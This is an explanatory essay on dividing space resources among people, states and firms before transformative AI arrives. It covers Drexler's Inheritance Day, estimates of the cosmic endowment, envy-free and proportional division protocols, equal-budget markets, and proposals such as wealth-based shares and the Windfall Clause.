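# Dividing resources among existing people, states and firms before transformative AI is built

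## What would be divided, among whom, and why beforehand

Pre-allocation means settling who is entitled to future resources before anyone builds transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the resources at stake have no owner today: the sunlight that misses the Earth, the matter in asteroids and planets, and, in the longer run, other stars and galaxies. Candidates for a share include everyone now alive, states, the firms that build AI and, on some views, people not yet born and AI systems.

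In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler made an early proposal of this kind, which was to give everyone alive on one chosen day, Inheritance Day, an equal and permanent share of space. The small literature since then consists of a few working papers, some forum debates, and essays from 2025 and 2026, many of them from Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. Most of these writers have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

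### Title, income and weight

An entitlement is a recognised claim, and people could hold such a claim on the same star in three different ways.

Recipients could hold title to a star, as Drexler had in mind, and so be free to use it, sell it or leave it alone. They could instead hold a right to income, with another body owning and managing the star and paying them part of the proceeds. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) takes up Drexler's plan but would keep most of each person's share in trust and release it slowly, which moves the plan partway from title towards income.

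The parties could instead hold weight in an AI's decisions. One AI system would manage the stars on behalf of several principals (the people or bodies it acts for), and the agreement would fix how much each principal's wishes count. A commenter on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* prefers this arrangement to splitting the universe between the United States and China. Each country would have some influence within a joint superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The commenter argues that two separate camps could threaten each other, go to war or waste resources in competition, whereas a single agent can compromise internally between two sets of values.

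Title and weight may produce much the same allocation when trust holds. Suppose one party cares only about nearby stars and the other only about the total number. A joint AI would give the near ones to the first party and a larger number of distant ones to the second, and two title-holders would reach the same division by trading. The difference matters when trust fails, because title depends on whoever enforces it. The post *On owning galaxies* argues against the assumption that property rights would survive the arrival of such AI. With weight, the principals rely instead on engineers to build it into the machine correctly, and may have no way to fix a mistake.

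### How much is unclaimed

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The standard estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares the power available at each scale:

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
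| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion |

The Earth therefore receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output. The Milky Way has roughly 200 billion stars, according to *A Map of the Universe*, most of them fainter than the Sun. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies beyond it are within reach, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An equal division among roughly eight billion people would give each person some 25 stars in the Milky Way, or two to three galaxies in the cosmic endowment.

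These numbers are upper limits. The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at the speed of light, and reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed, so ships at a tenth of light speed would reach about 20 million. It also assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. And 98 per cent of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. These limits change little in the argument about division, because even the Sun alone is an enormous resource compared with anything now in dispute on Earth.

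### Capital once labour loses its value

One reason for acting early is economic. Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation serves people's interests, imperfectly, as long as people have skill or capital to offer in exchange. Machines have already displaced much human mechanical skill, and AI that matches people at all mental work would displace the rest. The economy would also grow extraordinarily fast, with correspondingly high returns to capital. People with savings would do very well, but those who had lived on wages would have nothing left to sell.

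MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by considering income shares. If labour's share of income shrank a great deal and nobody redistributed, most income would go to the owners of capital and land as rent. Ownership is already more unequal than income, and people could no longer catch up by working hard.

Peterson and colleagues give a political reason for looking to space for the missing capital. People will resist having their existing wealth redistributed, but handing out what nobody has claimed takes nothing from anyone.

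The argument is reasonable but has two gaps. First, a government could support people through taxes and public payments without giving them any capital. The reply has to be that citizens lose bargaining power once the state no longer needs them as workers or soldiers, so the payments would depend on goodwill, which may not last. That seems right, though a state that can stop those payments can also refuse to recognise people's ownership of capital. Second, an asteroid earns its owner nothing until somebody can mine it, and wages may fall well before then. In the meantime, the owner could live on it only by selling, or borrowing against, a claim whose value nobody knows.

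The Coase theorem, which Peterson and colleagues invoke, gives some reason to expect that people would put the resources to good use however they were first divided, but it leaves open who would be rich. It holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs are negligible, trade leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome whoever owned what at the start. Some economists would say that the first division hardly matters for this reason. But an outcome is Pareto-optimal whenever nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is a weak standard. A solar system with a single owner would meet it if that owner would mind losing any asteroid.

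It does matter for how claims are made, however. People have usually acquired empty land by homesteading, which means getting there first and developing it. Peterson and colleagues object that would-be homesteaders spend much of the land's value racing to occupy it. Deciding ownership beforehand would avoid that expense.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Given the arguments so far, society could still wait until wages collapse and hand out shares then. The case for dividing resources before transformative AI is built depends on what a leading state or company might do in the meantime.

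MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a precedent. It grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire fifty times as large by 1900, partly through better military technology, and the modern state still draws strength from that territory. The leader in AI and robotics could repeat this in space without fighting anyone. By Ord's figures, a company that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have two million times as much power as all the sunlight falling on the Earth provides. Its rivals would no longer matter, even if they had lost nothing in absolute terms.

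A small lead can also widen by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which growth keeps speeding up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²). A leader one unit of time ahead on the same curve has size e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times the follower's size. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, with size e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7. In the toy model, then, a follower who copies the leader exactly still falls further behind, though this doesn't prove that real economies would behave the same way.

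Such a process ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of nearly everything against all opposition. What the holder then did with space might be locked in, meaning practically impossible to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of light speed would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. They also suspect that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers would keep what they took. This is the weakest step in the argument, because they know of no standard treatment of the question and nobody has any experience of war between stars. The claim about the solar system is much less speculative, and it is enough on its own to make the timing matter.

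### Dividing afterwards, or leaving it to the AI

Those who would rather not bargain now have two other courses open to them. They could divide the resources once transformative AI exists and the facts are clearer. The difficulty is that by then somebody may have won. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China might each promise today to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty, since neither knows which of them will lead. Once one has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. (How much each side gains from the early bargain depends on its attitude to risk, and takes some arithmetic.)

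A winner might still be generous, and it could make everyone else rich by giving away a tiny share of its resources. One millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the winner would be unlikely to give others the power to refuse its terms.

The other course is to build an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its principals intend, and let it work out a fair division. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with leaving many problems to AI. It makes little sense, for instance, to search by hand for drugs that an AI will soon find quickly. But an AI has to be aligned with someone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that whoever builds a superintelligence must decide on its chain of command or write its constitution, and that the obvious default gives the final say to the project's governing board. Leaving the division to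 the AI therefore still distributes influence over its decisions, possibly all of it to a few people. If the AI is to consult everyone, someone has to arrange that before it takes charge, and that arrangement is itself a pre-allocation.

### The case for waiting

Most people who have thought about these questions favor waiting. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which argues for some early agreements, describes the widely held view that humanity should not bind itself until it knows much more about the world after an intelligence explosion and has reflected at length on its values.

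The philosopher William MacAskill addresses the moral side of this in *Better Futures* (2025). He argues that we have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He would aim for "viatopia", a society that is safe from catastrophe, keeps many possible futures open and makes its major decisions thoughtfully. One version is the "long reflection", a period of deliberation before anyone takes any irreversible step.

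Parties can also be ignorant of basic facts about what they are dividing. The forum post *Carving up the future* notes that within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the Americas between them. They had no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that line. Mistakes may be harder to repair after transformative AI than before, since a person who signs away a share for too little could not earn it back by working.

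There is no physical reason to hurry. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent. If a century of thought improved the eventual outcome by even a thousandth of one per cent, the gain would be many times larger than the loss from the delay.

This is a strong case, and the numbers in it are hard to dispute. But Ord's calculation applies to a civilisation that decides as one when to set out. Where there are rivals, a party that waits may lose everything to one that doesn't, so advocates of delay also need an early agreement that everyone will wait. Forethought suggests several forms, including a requirement of multilateral approval before anyone claims space resources, or limits that begin to apply once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size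 of Earth's. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes either getting states to accept that grabbing space resources is illegal or, on the assumption that such a ban will break down, working out a good system of allocation in advance. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a freeze would hold.

A division also decides less than MacAskill's objection implies. It settles who holds a share but can leave open what they do with it, so a billion owners might go on reflecting for as long as they liked. It still requires some moral judgement, because someone must decide who counts as a claimant. Whether future people and digital minds (minds that run on computers) count is the kind of question on which people hope to become wiser.

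One compromise is to make early entitlements expire. Forethought cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms opened five years later, and those terms took effect four years after that. The provisional start helped to bring in countries other than the United States. Expiring shares in space would limit the harm from a foolish first division, but they would also be less valuable as capital. Few people would pay much for a claim on an asteroid that lapses in twenty years, perhaps before anyone can mine it. The holder would then have to bargain again, possibly with a winner who no longer needed to make a deal.

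## Equal shares for everyone alive on one day

Inheritance Day comes from a note at the back of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology. Drexler predicted that self-copying machines able to build things atom by atom would combine with AI to make people enormously rich. They could build a million times the Earth's land area from the material of the solar system. He thought that making everyone wealthy would then only require dividing the unclaimed resources of space so that each person got a significant share.

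Under the plan, people agree on a date, and everyone alive on that date receives an equal share of space as "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership". The distribution happens only once. Owners may use, sell or give away their shares, and those who want children provide for them out of their own holdings, so people born later depend on those born earlier. Drexler assumed that defensive systems, which he called active shields, would protect owners from attack and theft.

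He proposed 12 April 2011, the fiftieth anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight and the thirtieth of the first space shuttle's, so it commemorated achievements by both superpowers. To deter people from exploiting the date, he added that if anyone found a way to multiply human reproduction by ten or more before then, Inheritance Day would immediately move to 12 April of the preceding year, and officials could complete the paperwork later. The day passed without any distribution. Roughly two billion children have been born since, and none of them would have had a share in their own right.

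The anniversary was meant to make the date stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied coordination games, in which people do well if they all settle on the same answer and badly if they don't. They often succeed by picking whatever stands out, because each expects the others to pick it too. Drexler thought that equal division stood out in this way, and that somebody should publicise a specific date as early as possible so that it would stand out as well. He expected the plan to appeal across the political spectrum, to socialists because it offered equal riches for all and to libertarians because it violated nobody's property rights.

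Schelling's reasoning suits parties who all prefer agreement to no agreement. It applies less well to a state or company that expects to take most of space without one. Equal division also stands out only once people have decided what to count. Diplomats used to giving each state one vote might find equal shares for countries just as natural, although Tuvalu's share per citizen would then be over a hundred thousand times India's.

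Drexler proposed the plan to share out a new abundance. Peterson and colleagues took it up 31 years later so that people would have something to trade once AI had made their labour worthless. They treat a basic income as a separate question, since a society could adopt either policy or both.

### Homesteading and redistribution

The obvious alternative is homesteading, which Drexler traced to John Locke's principle that people come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it. A farmer could clear only so much land, but in space somebody could release a self-copying machine that reworked, and so claimed, every unowned object as fast as it could reach them. Drexler saw little moral justification for giving everything to the machine's owner.

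Peterson and colleagues object to the cost of the race rather than to its result. A textbook model gives some idea of how large that cost could be. Suppose *n* equally capable rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends whatever maximises its own expected profit, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, which is half for two rivals and nine-tenths for ten.

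Some of that money would buy rockets and robots that are useful anyway, so the waste would be smaller. Homesteading also rewards whoever does the development, which an equal grant doesn't. Under Inheritance Day, a mining company would have to buy or lease its asteroids from people who had done nothing to earn them. That may be fair, but it would make mining more expensive for the company.

The other alternative is redistribution, for which the two works discuss different policies. Drexler considered dividing space equally and redividing it indefinitely as the population changed. Without strict, compulsory limits on childbearing, he argued, some groups would keep growing exponentially and absorb an ever larger part of the total. This would reduce everyone's standard of living to the lowest level at which any group could still reproduce. If 1 per cent of humanity doubled its numbers every 25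 years while the rest stayed constant, the growing group would make up half of humanity after about 165 years and 99 per cent after about 330.

Birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, so the process could take much longer than this. But the objection holds if even one group keeps growing, and Drexler was considering very long periods. A single distribution avoids the problem because a family that grows quickly divides only its own share.

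Peterson and colleagues consider redistributing existing wealth, which its owners would resist. Handing out shares of space avoids that problem but would still have opponents. A company that expects to win a race for the asteroids would lose that prospect. Others think nobody should own space. *Star Wars*, an essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, defends space's status as a commons under the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Whether the ban covers private owners as well as states is disputed. According to Common Wealth, the accepted reading until recently was that it did, since private property depends on a state to guarantee it. Drexler cited the idea of space as the common heritage of mankind to support dividing it up, but the same idea also supports keeping it undivided. People who want it undivided would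 regard eight billion private titles as a loss.

### What the Coase theorem assumes

An equal grant would give asteroids to people who don't know what to do with them. By the Coase theorem, this shouldn't matter much, because the owners could sell to somebody better placed to use them. But the theorem holds only if ownership is clear, bargaining is easy, nobody can take an asteroid by force, and buyers and sellers have a fair idea of what they are trading.

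Peterson and colleagues say that they leave out the costs of bargaining, but with eight billion owners those costs might be the main difficulty. Suppose a builder wants a compact block of a million stars in the Milky Way. If each person owns 25 stars, the builder would have to buy out 40,000 people, and the last few could hold out for most of the project's profit. Governments deal with this problem today through compulsory purchase, which Inheritance Day doesn't provide for.

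Distance also makes contracts harder to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical bargain between two distant owners. One owner keeps the bargain for two million years before being able to react to the other's cheating. The news takes even longer to reach the cheat's other trading partners, so a bad reputation is a weak deterrent. This matters much less within the solar system, where messages take hours.

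The assumption about knowledge is doubtful too. Peterson and colleagues accept that most people have no experience of managing capital, let alone space resources, which is why they would keep most of each share in trust at first. This seems sensible, but for some time the trustees would then control most of what the theorem assumes the owners will trade.

Equal shares could lead to a different use of space than a few large owners would choose, even if trade went perfectly in both cases. Economists sometimes claim a stronger version of the theorem, in which a resource ends up in the same use whoever owned it first. That requires people's wants to stay the same as they become richer or poorer, which is rarely true. For example, a poor woman might sell a star that she would never give up if she were rich.

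### Equal by what measure?

Drexler called the meaning of equal division "a messy question best left to lawyers". Tracy Harms addressed it in "Dividing the Cosmic Pie", a paper for NanoCon, a conference held in Seattle in February 1989 (Cramer, *Report on Nanocon 1*, 1989). Peterson and colleagues cite the paper for the point that an equal share depends on how each person values it, and that people may value the same thing very differently. They regard the problem as unsolved.

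Even if everyone had the same tastes, it would be hard to choose a measure. By the figures given earlier, an equal share of the Milky Way is about 25 stars, or about 5 × 10²⁷ watts, the output of some 12 Suns. Somebody who received 25 red dwarfs, each a hundredth as bright as the Sun, would have an equal share of the stars but only about a fiftieth of an equal share of the power. But red dwarfs burn for far longer than bright stars, so a patient owner might prefer them. Distance also complicates the choice, because near stars are useful sooner but are far fewer than distant ones.

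One response is that rough equality is enough when there is so much to share. Drexler made a similar argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference. Suppose that two parties hold one unit each. If the total grows by half, to three units, and one party takes 90 per cent, the other is left with 0.3, much less than it had before. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, the same split leaves the other party with 200. Drexler concluded that the important thing is to divide the gains in some reasonable way. Peterson and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment from the investor Jaan Tallinn, in which humanity negotiates with a powerful alien fleet and keeps only one galaxy. By Tallinn's count, that would still provide 50 star systems for every person alive.

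This is persuasive if people soon run out of things to want. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 forum post about a scenario that ends with unequal holdings of galaxies, argues that they may not. A bigger mansion eventually adds little, but resources also provide computing power for one's own mind and years of life, roughly in proportion to their amount. On that view, someone who owns a thousand galaxies lives about a thousand times as long as someone who owns one. It is hard to guess what anyone would want after the first billion years. But if the post is right, half the share is about half as good, and a careless measure of equality could do a lot of harm.

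### Proportional and envy-free shares

Economists and mathematicians have a way to avoid choosing a single measure, which is to let each person's own valuation decide. Write V<sub>i</sub>(X) for the value that person *i* puts on a bundle X, and X<sub>i</sub> for the bundle that *i* receives. With *n* claimants, a division is proportional if everyone gets at least 1/*n* of the total by their own valuation:

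V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(everything)/*n* for every *i*.

It is envy-free if nobody prefers another's share to their own:

V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) for every *i* and *j*.

If everything has been shared out, an envy-free division is also proportional, because a share at least as good as each of the *n* shares is worth at least their average. With three or more people, a proportional division need not be envy-free. For example, someone who values the three shares at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and receives the first has more than a third of the total value but would prefer the second.

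Suppose two claimants, A and B, are dividing two kinds of star. A values all the near stars at 0.8 and all the far stars at 0.2, while B values them at 0.4 and 0.6. If each receives half of the near stars and half of the far ones, each has a share worth 0.5, and neither envies the other because the shares are identical. But both would do better if A took the near stars and B took the far ones, for values of 0.8 and 0.6. Neither would envy the other then either, since A would value B's share at only 0.2 and B would value A's at 0.4.

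Peterson and colleagues suggest cut-and-choose as a promising method. One person divides the resources into two parts, and the other takes whichever part they prefer. If the total is worth 1 to each person, the cutter can guarantee themselves 0.5 by making two parts they value equally. The chooser is also guaranteed at least 0.5, because the values they assign to the two parts add up to 1.

The outcome still depends on who cuts and what the cutter knows. Suppose A doesn't know B's tastes and puts five-eighths of the near stars on one side and everything else on the other. A values each side at 0.5, and B takes the second, which B values at 0.75. If A knows B's tastes, A can do much better by putting slightly more than five-sixths of the far stars on one side and everything else on the other. B values the first side at just over 0.5 and takes it, which leaves A with a side that A values at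 about 0.83.

| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A gets 5/8 of the near stars, B the rest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B gets 5/6 of the far stars, A the rest | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| A gets the near stars, B the far ones | 0.80 | 0.60 |

All four divisions are envy-free, and all but the first are Pareto-optimal. Requiring a division to be envy-free therefore rules out the worst treatment of either party but doesn't determine how they should split the gain from their different tastes.

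### More than two claimants

The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus presented the general problem to an economists' meeting in Washington in 1947 as dividing a cake whose parts people value differently. Two mathematicians independently found an envy-free method for three people around 1960. A method for any number of people followed in 1995, but it had no limit on how many questions it might need, even for four people. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2015) gave a method for four people that needs at most 203 cuts. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) then gave a bounded method for any number of people.

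In their protocol, one person, the cutter, first divides the cake into *n* pieces that he or she values equally. The others then compete for the pieces they like best. When several people want the same piece, each marks how much they would trim off it to make it only as good as their next choice. Everyone ends up with one piece, possibly trimmed, and envies nobody. The participants then repeat the procedure on the trimmings.

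By itself this could go on forever, because there may always be something left. Aziz and Mackenzie avoid this with a relation they call domination. Person *i* dominates person *j* if *i* would not envy *j* even if *j* received all the remaining cake. Once every member of one group dominates everyone outside it, that group can leave and let the others divide the remainder, which is the same problem with fewer people. Much of the protocol consists of exchanging pieces to create such a group.

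Aziz and Mackenzie proved that, for *n* people, the number of questions never exceeds a tower of six *n*'s, each the exponent of the one below it. For five people, the top two fives make 5⁵, or 3,125. The next step gives 5 to the power of 3,125, a number with 2,185 digits, and three more steps remain. They did not try to tighten this bound, so a real division might finish much sooner. But any envy-free method of this kind needs on the order of *n*² questions in the worst case. For eight billion people, that is roughly eight billion questions each.

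Division without envy is easier if some of the cake can be left undivided. Aziz and Mackenzie can then give each of five people at least a fifth of the whole, without envy, in at most about 1.2 billion questions. Proportional division of the entire cake is easier still. They cite a 1984 method by Shimon Even and Azaria Paz that needs on the order of *n* log *n* questions for *n* people. Everyone marks the point that they think halves the cake, and somebody cuts at the middle mark. Those who marked to the left of the cut share the left part, the others share the right part, and each group repeats the process. Eight billion people would need 33 rounds. Each would receive a fair share by their own valuation, although many might still prefer someone else's.

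Envy-free shares can also be awkward to own. With three or more people, no finite procedure can guarantee everyone a single unbroken piece without envy. A claimant might get territory scattered across the galaxy, with other people's stars in between.

### Equal budgets

These procedures are unnecessary if people will accept identical shares in a common pool. If everyone gets one eight-billionth of every star, nobody can prefer another person's share, whatever their tastes. This is the first row of the table on a larger scale, and it has the same defect, since people with different tastes will hold things they would rather trade.

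A market can correct that if everyone receives the same amount of an artificial currency that buys only stars. An auctioneer announces prices and adjusts them until buyers want exactly what is available. Nobody then prefers another person's bundle to their own, because they could have bought it with the same budget at the same prices. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) calls a division fair if it is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Under standard assumptions, a market with equal budgets meets both conditions.

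In the example, suppose A and B have one token each, and the near stars cost one token in total, as do the far stars. A gets 0.8 of value per token from near stars and 0.2 from far ones, so A buys all the near stars. B gets 0.4 from near stars and 0.6 from far ones, so B buys all the far stars. Both have then spent their tokens, and no stars are left over. A ends up with 0.8 and B with 0.6, as in the last row of the table. No other prices would clear the market.

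Prices change when tastes conflict. Suppose B valued the near stars at 0.7 and the far ones at 0.3. At equal prices, both A and B would want only near stars. For the market to clear, the price of the near stars has to rise to 1.4 tokens and the price of the far ones has to fall to 0.6. A then buys about 71 per cent of the near stars, worth 0.57 to A. B buys the other 29 per cent and all the far stars, worth 0.5 to B. B now does no better than under a half-and-half division, because a claimant gains from a market mainly when it wants things that others don't.

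The philosopher Ronald Dworkin based a theory of equality on a similar device. He imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an empty island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid, until nobody would trade their bundle for anyone else's. Dworkin called this the envy test, though it has nothing to do with the emotion of envy, according to Pomona College's course notes, *Dworkin Notes for September 24*. According to the notes, Dworkin used a market because he thought the size of a person's share should reflect how much other people lose by going without those things, and an auction measures this by how much they would have bid.

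An equal share can be defined without a market, although according to the course notes Dworkin's view implies otherwise. Identical shares pass the envy test without one, and so does cut-and-choose. Dworkin's auction is fair because the budgets are equal. If one survivor had started with most of the clamshells, there would still have been prices, but also plenty of envy. The auction does answer Drexler's messy question of how many red dwarfs equal one bright star, because the bidders decide it between them and nobody else has to.

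In principle, Inheritance Day could start with equal budgets, or with identical shares that people trade at common market prices. Private bargains would be less reliable, because if two people with the same tastes start with the same shares and one bargains better, the other will envy what that person ends up with.

### Where the theory breaks down

All these methods assume that people know what they want. Hardly anyone today has a considered preference between near and far stars, and nobody knows what either will be good for. A division that is envy-free on the day may not remain so. Suppose B takes the far stars and engineers later discover that no ship can reach them. B then has nothing and would prefer A's share. If each had held half of the near stars and half of the far ones, they would have lost equally. This is a good reason to begin with identical shares in a pool and put off assigning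 particular stars until people know more. But someone has to manage the pool in the meantime, and eight billion shareholders would have little control over the managers.

Equal budgets also make no allowance for need. Two people may want the same things from life, but one may need far more resources to get them because of a disability. The envy test misses this difference when it is applied to bundles of stars. To address this among his islanders, Dworkin added an imaginary insurance market, in which people buy cover before they know what misfortunes they will have, but Drexler's plan has no similar provision.

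People can also lie about what they want. In the original example, B values near stars at 0.4 and far ones at 0.6, and gets 0.6 from the market. If B pretends to value them at 0.7 and 0.3, the prices move to 1.4 and 0.6 as before. B then receives all the far stars and 29 per cent of the near ones, a bundle it really values at 0.71, while A's share falls from 0.8 to 0.57. One bidder among eight billion can hardly move a price, so a large number of claimants reduces this problem, even though it makes cake-cutting hopeless. But if states bid on behalf of their citizens, a few would be large enough to gain from lying.

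The hardest cases arise when one person's use of a star affects others. Cake-cutting theory assumes that each piece has a fixed value to each person, whatever happens to the rest of the cake, and that the values of separate pieces add up. But stars may be worth more in a cluster than apart, and an owner may use them to build weapons or in ways others find appalling. Suppose B does something with the far stars that A regards as a loss of 0.4. A's total falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is less than A would have had under the half-and-half division if B had done nothing objectionable. A still wouldn't want to exchange bundles, so the division passes the envy test even though A has good reason to complain.

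Ronald Coase originally studied this kind of conflict between neighbours and proposed that they bargain. A could pay B to stop, and both would gain if stopping cost B less than it was worth to A. This is plausible for two people, but if a billion people object to what B is doing, each will be tempted to let the others pay, and B has an incentive to threaten worse things to be paid not to do them.

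The same temptation arises with projects that benefit everybody whether or not they contribute. Forethought's possible examples on a galactic scale are scientific research, defence against aliens, and setting aside resources for impartial moral purposes. It suggests compulsory taxation may be the best way to pay for them. Drexler's active shields would stop owners from robbing one another but wouldn't raise money. If the owners are to pay for such projects, someone must decide before Inheritance Day whether the shares carry a tax and who may set it, because every owner will have a reason to refuse one afterwards.

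## Shares by present wealth or by ownership of AI companies

An equal division needs an agreement, and there may never be one. Without it, if property law survives the arrival of transformative AI, space will go to whoever can pay for the ships and machines that reach it. *On owning galaxies* attributes the assumption that property law will survive to a lack of imagination.

*If the stars were given out today* calculates what each person would get if the stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. It uses an estimate of total world wealth from the bank UBS, $450 trillion, and a low estimate of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so a person would get one star for about every $4,500 they own.

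| Net worth | People | Share of world wealth | Milky Way stars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% of population | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |
| *of whom* $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 2.5% | about 930,000 |
| *of whom* over $50 billion | 26 people | 0.6% | about 24.5 million |

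The same 100 billion stars divided equally would give everyone 12 or 13. Anyone who owns less than about $56,000, which is most people, would therefore get fewer stars under a division by wealth. If the whole cosmic endowment were available, even the poorest group would average about three billion stars each.

### Why AI would make ownership matter more

Today's wealth is probably a poor guide to the outcome, because AI would change which kinds of wealth earn an income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns.

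Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so as capital accumulated, each new machine brought in less income, and workers with more tools earned more. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that could do every job would end this pattern. New machines would no longer need workers, so they would keep bringing in income however many there already were, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

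Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would raise the coefficient for income to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The coefficient for shares in public companies is well over 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans own no such shares, while ownership of private AI firms is even more concentrated.

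Small differences in returns would then compound. If a large fortune grows at 20 per cent a year and a small one at 15 per cent, the ratio between them doubles about every 16 years and reaches 70 times its starting value after a century. Nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved most of their income and took the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. When he shared the essay, Patel wrote that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably control all the galaxies.

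Plans to hand out space also have a timing problem. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and Trammell and Patel think this figure may stay low for a long time. It would approach 100 per cent only when people had filled the available room with solar panels and robot factories. If that is right, people could lose their wages long before asteroids earn them any significant income, and patient investors would have good reason to buy up their shares in the meantime.

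### Would permanent inequality be so bad?

An essay by Rudolf Laine helped inspire a Silicon Valley joke about how many years are left to escape the "permanent underclass". The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). Laine accepts that governments may keep everyone comfortable. He worries that AI would replace founders as well as employees, so that nobody could rise by talent and the important people would be those whose families had done well before the transition.

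Alexander thinks it quite likely that voters would tax such fortunes away. They may oppose wealth taxes while capitalism drives growth, but might feel less generous towards immortal billionaires with no work to do. He also points out that 3,000 billionaires can't settle 400 billion stars by themselves, so they would need colonists and might have to compete for them by offering good living conditions. This is a fair reply to fears of poverty, but it doesn't address Laine's complaint, since people on a billionaire's planet would still live under somebody else's rules.

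Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution is possible, and they expect it to become easier to justify once high incomes are no longer a reward for effort, but they worry that capital can move. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, and in less than a year at 100 per cent. A tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and factories in space might be outside every country's jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to coordinate a worldwide tax, though they have little hope of one.

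In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander argues that even if a few oligarchs take everything, their charity would provide for everybody else. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case for other people is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), also notes that a winner could cheaply make everyone else rich, but he doesn't rely on this. Generous people may not stay generous after such an upheaval, and many people want to be ahead of others, but abundance can't put everyone ahead. The prospect may also seem too unreal to reassure anyone now.

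### Promising to give away a windfall

A contract would be more dependable than a rich person's good intentions. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI firms voluntarily bind themselves to donate part of their profits if these become extraordinarily large. As a rough threshold, they suggest annual pre-tax profits of 1 per cent of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion. The amount a firm owes would depend on its profits relative to world output, with small payments starting a little below the threshold.

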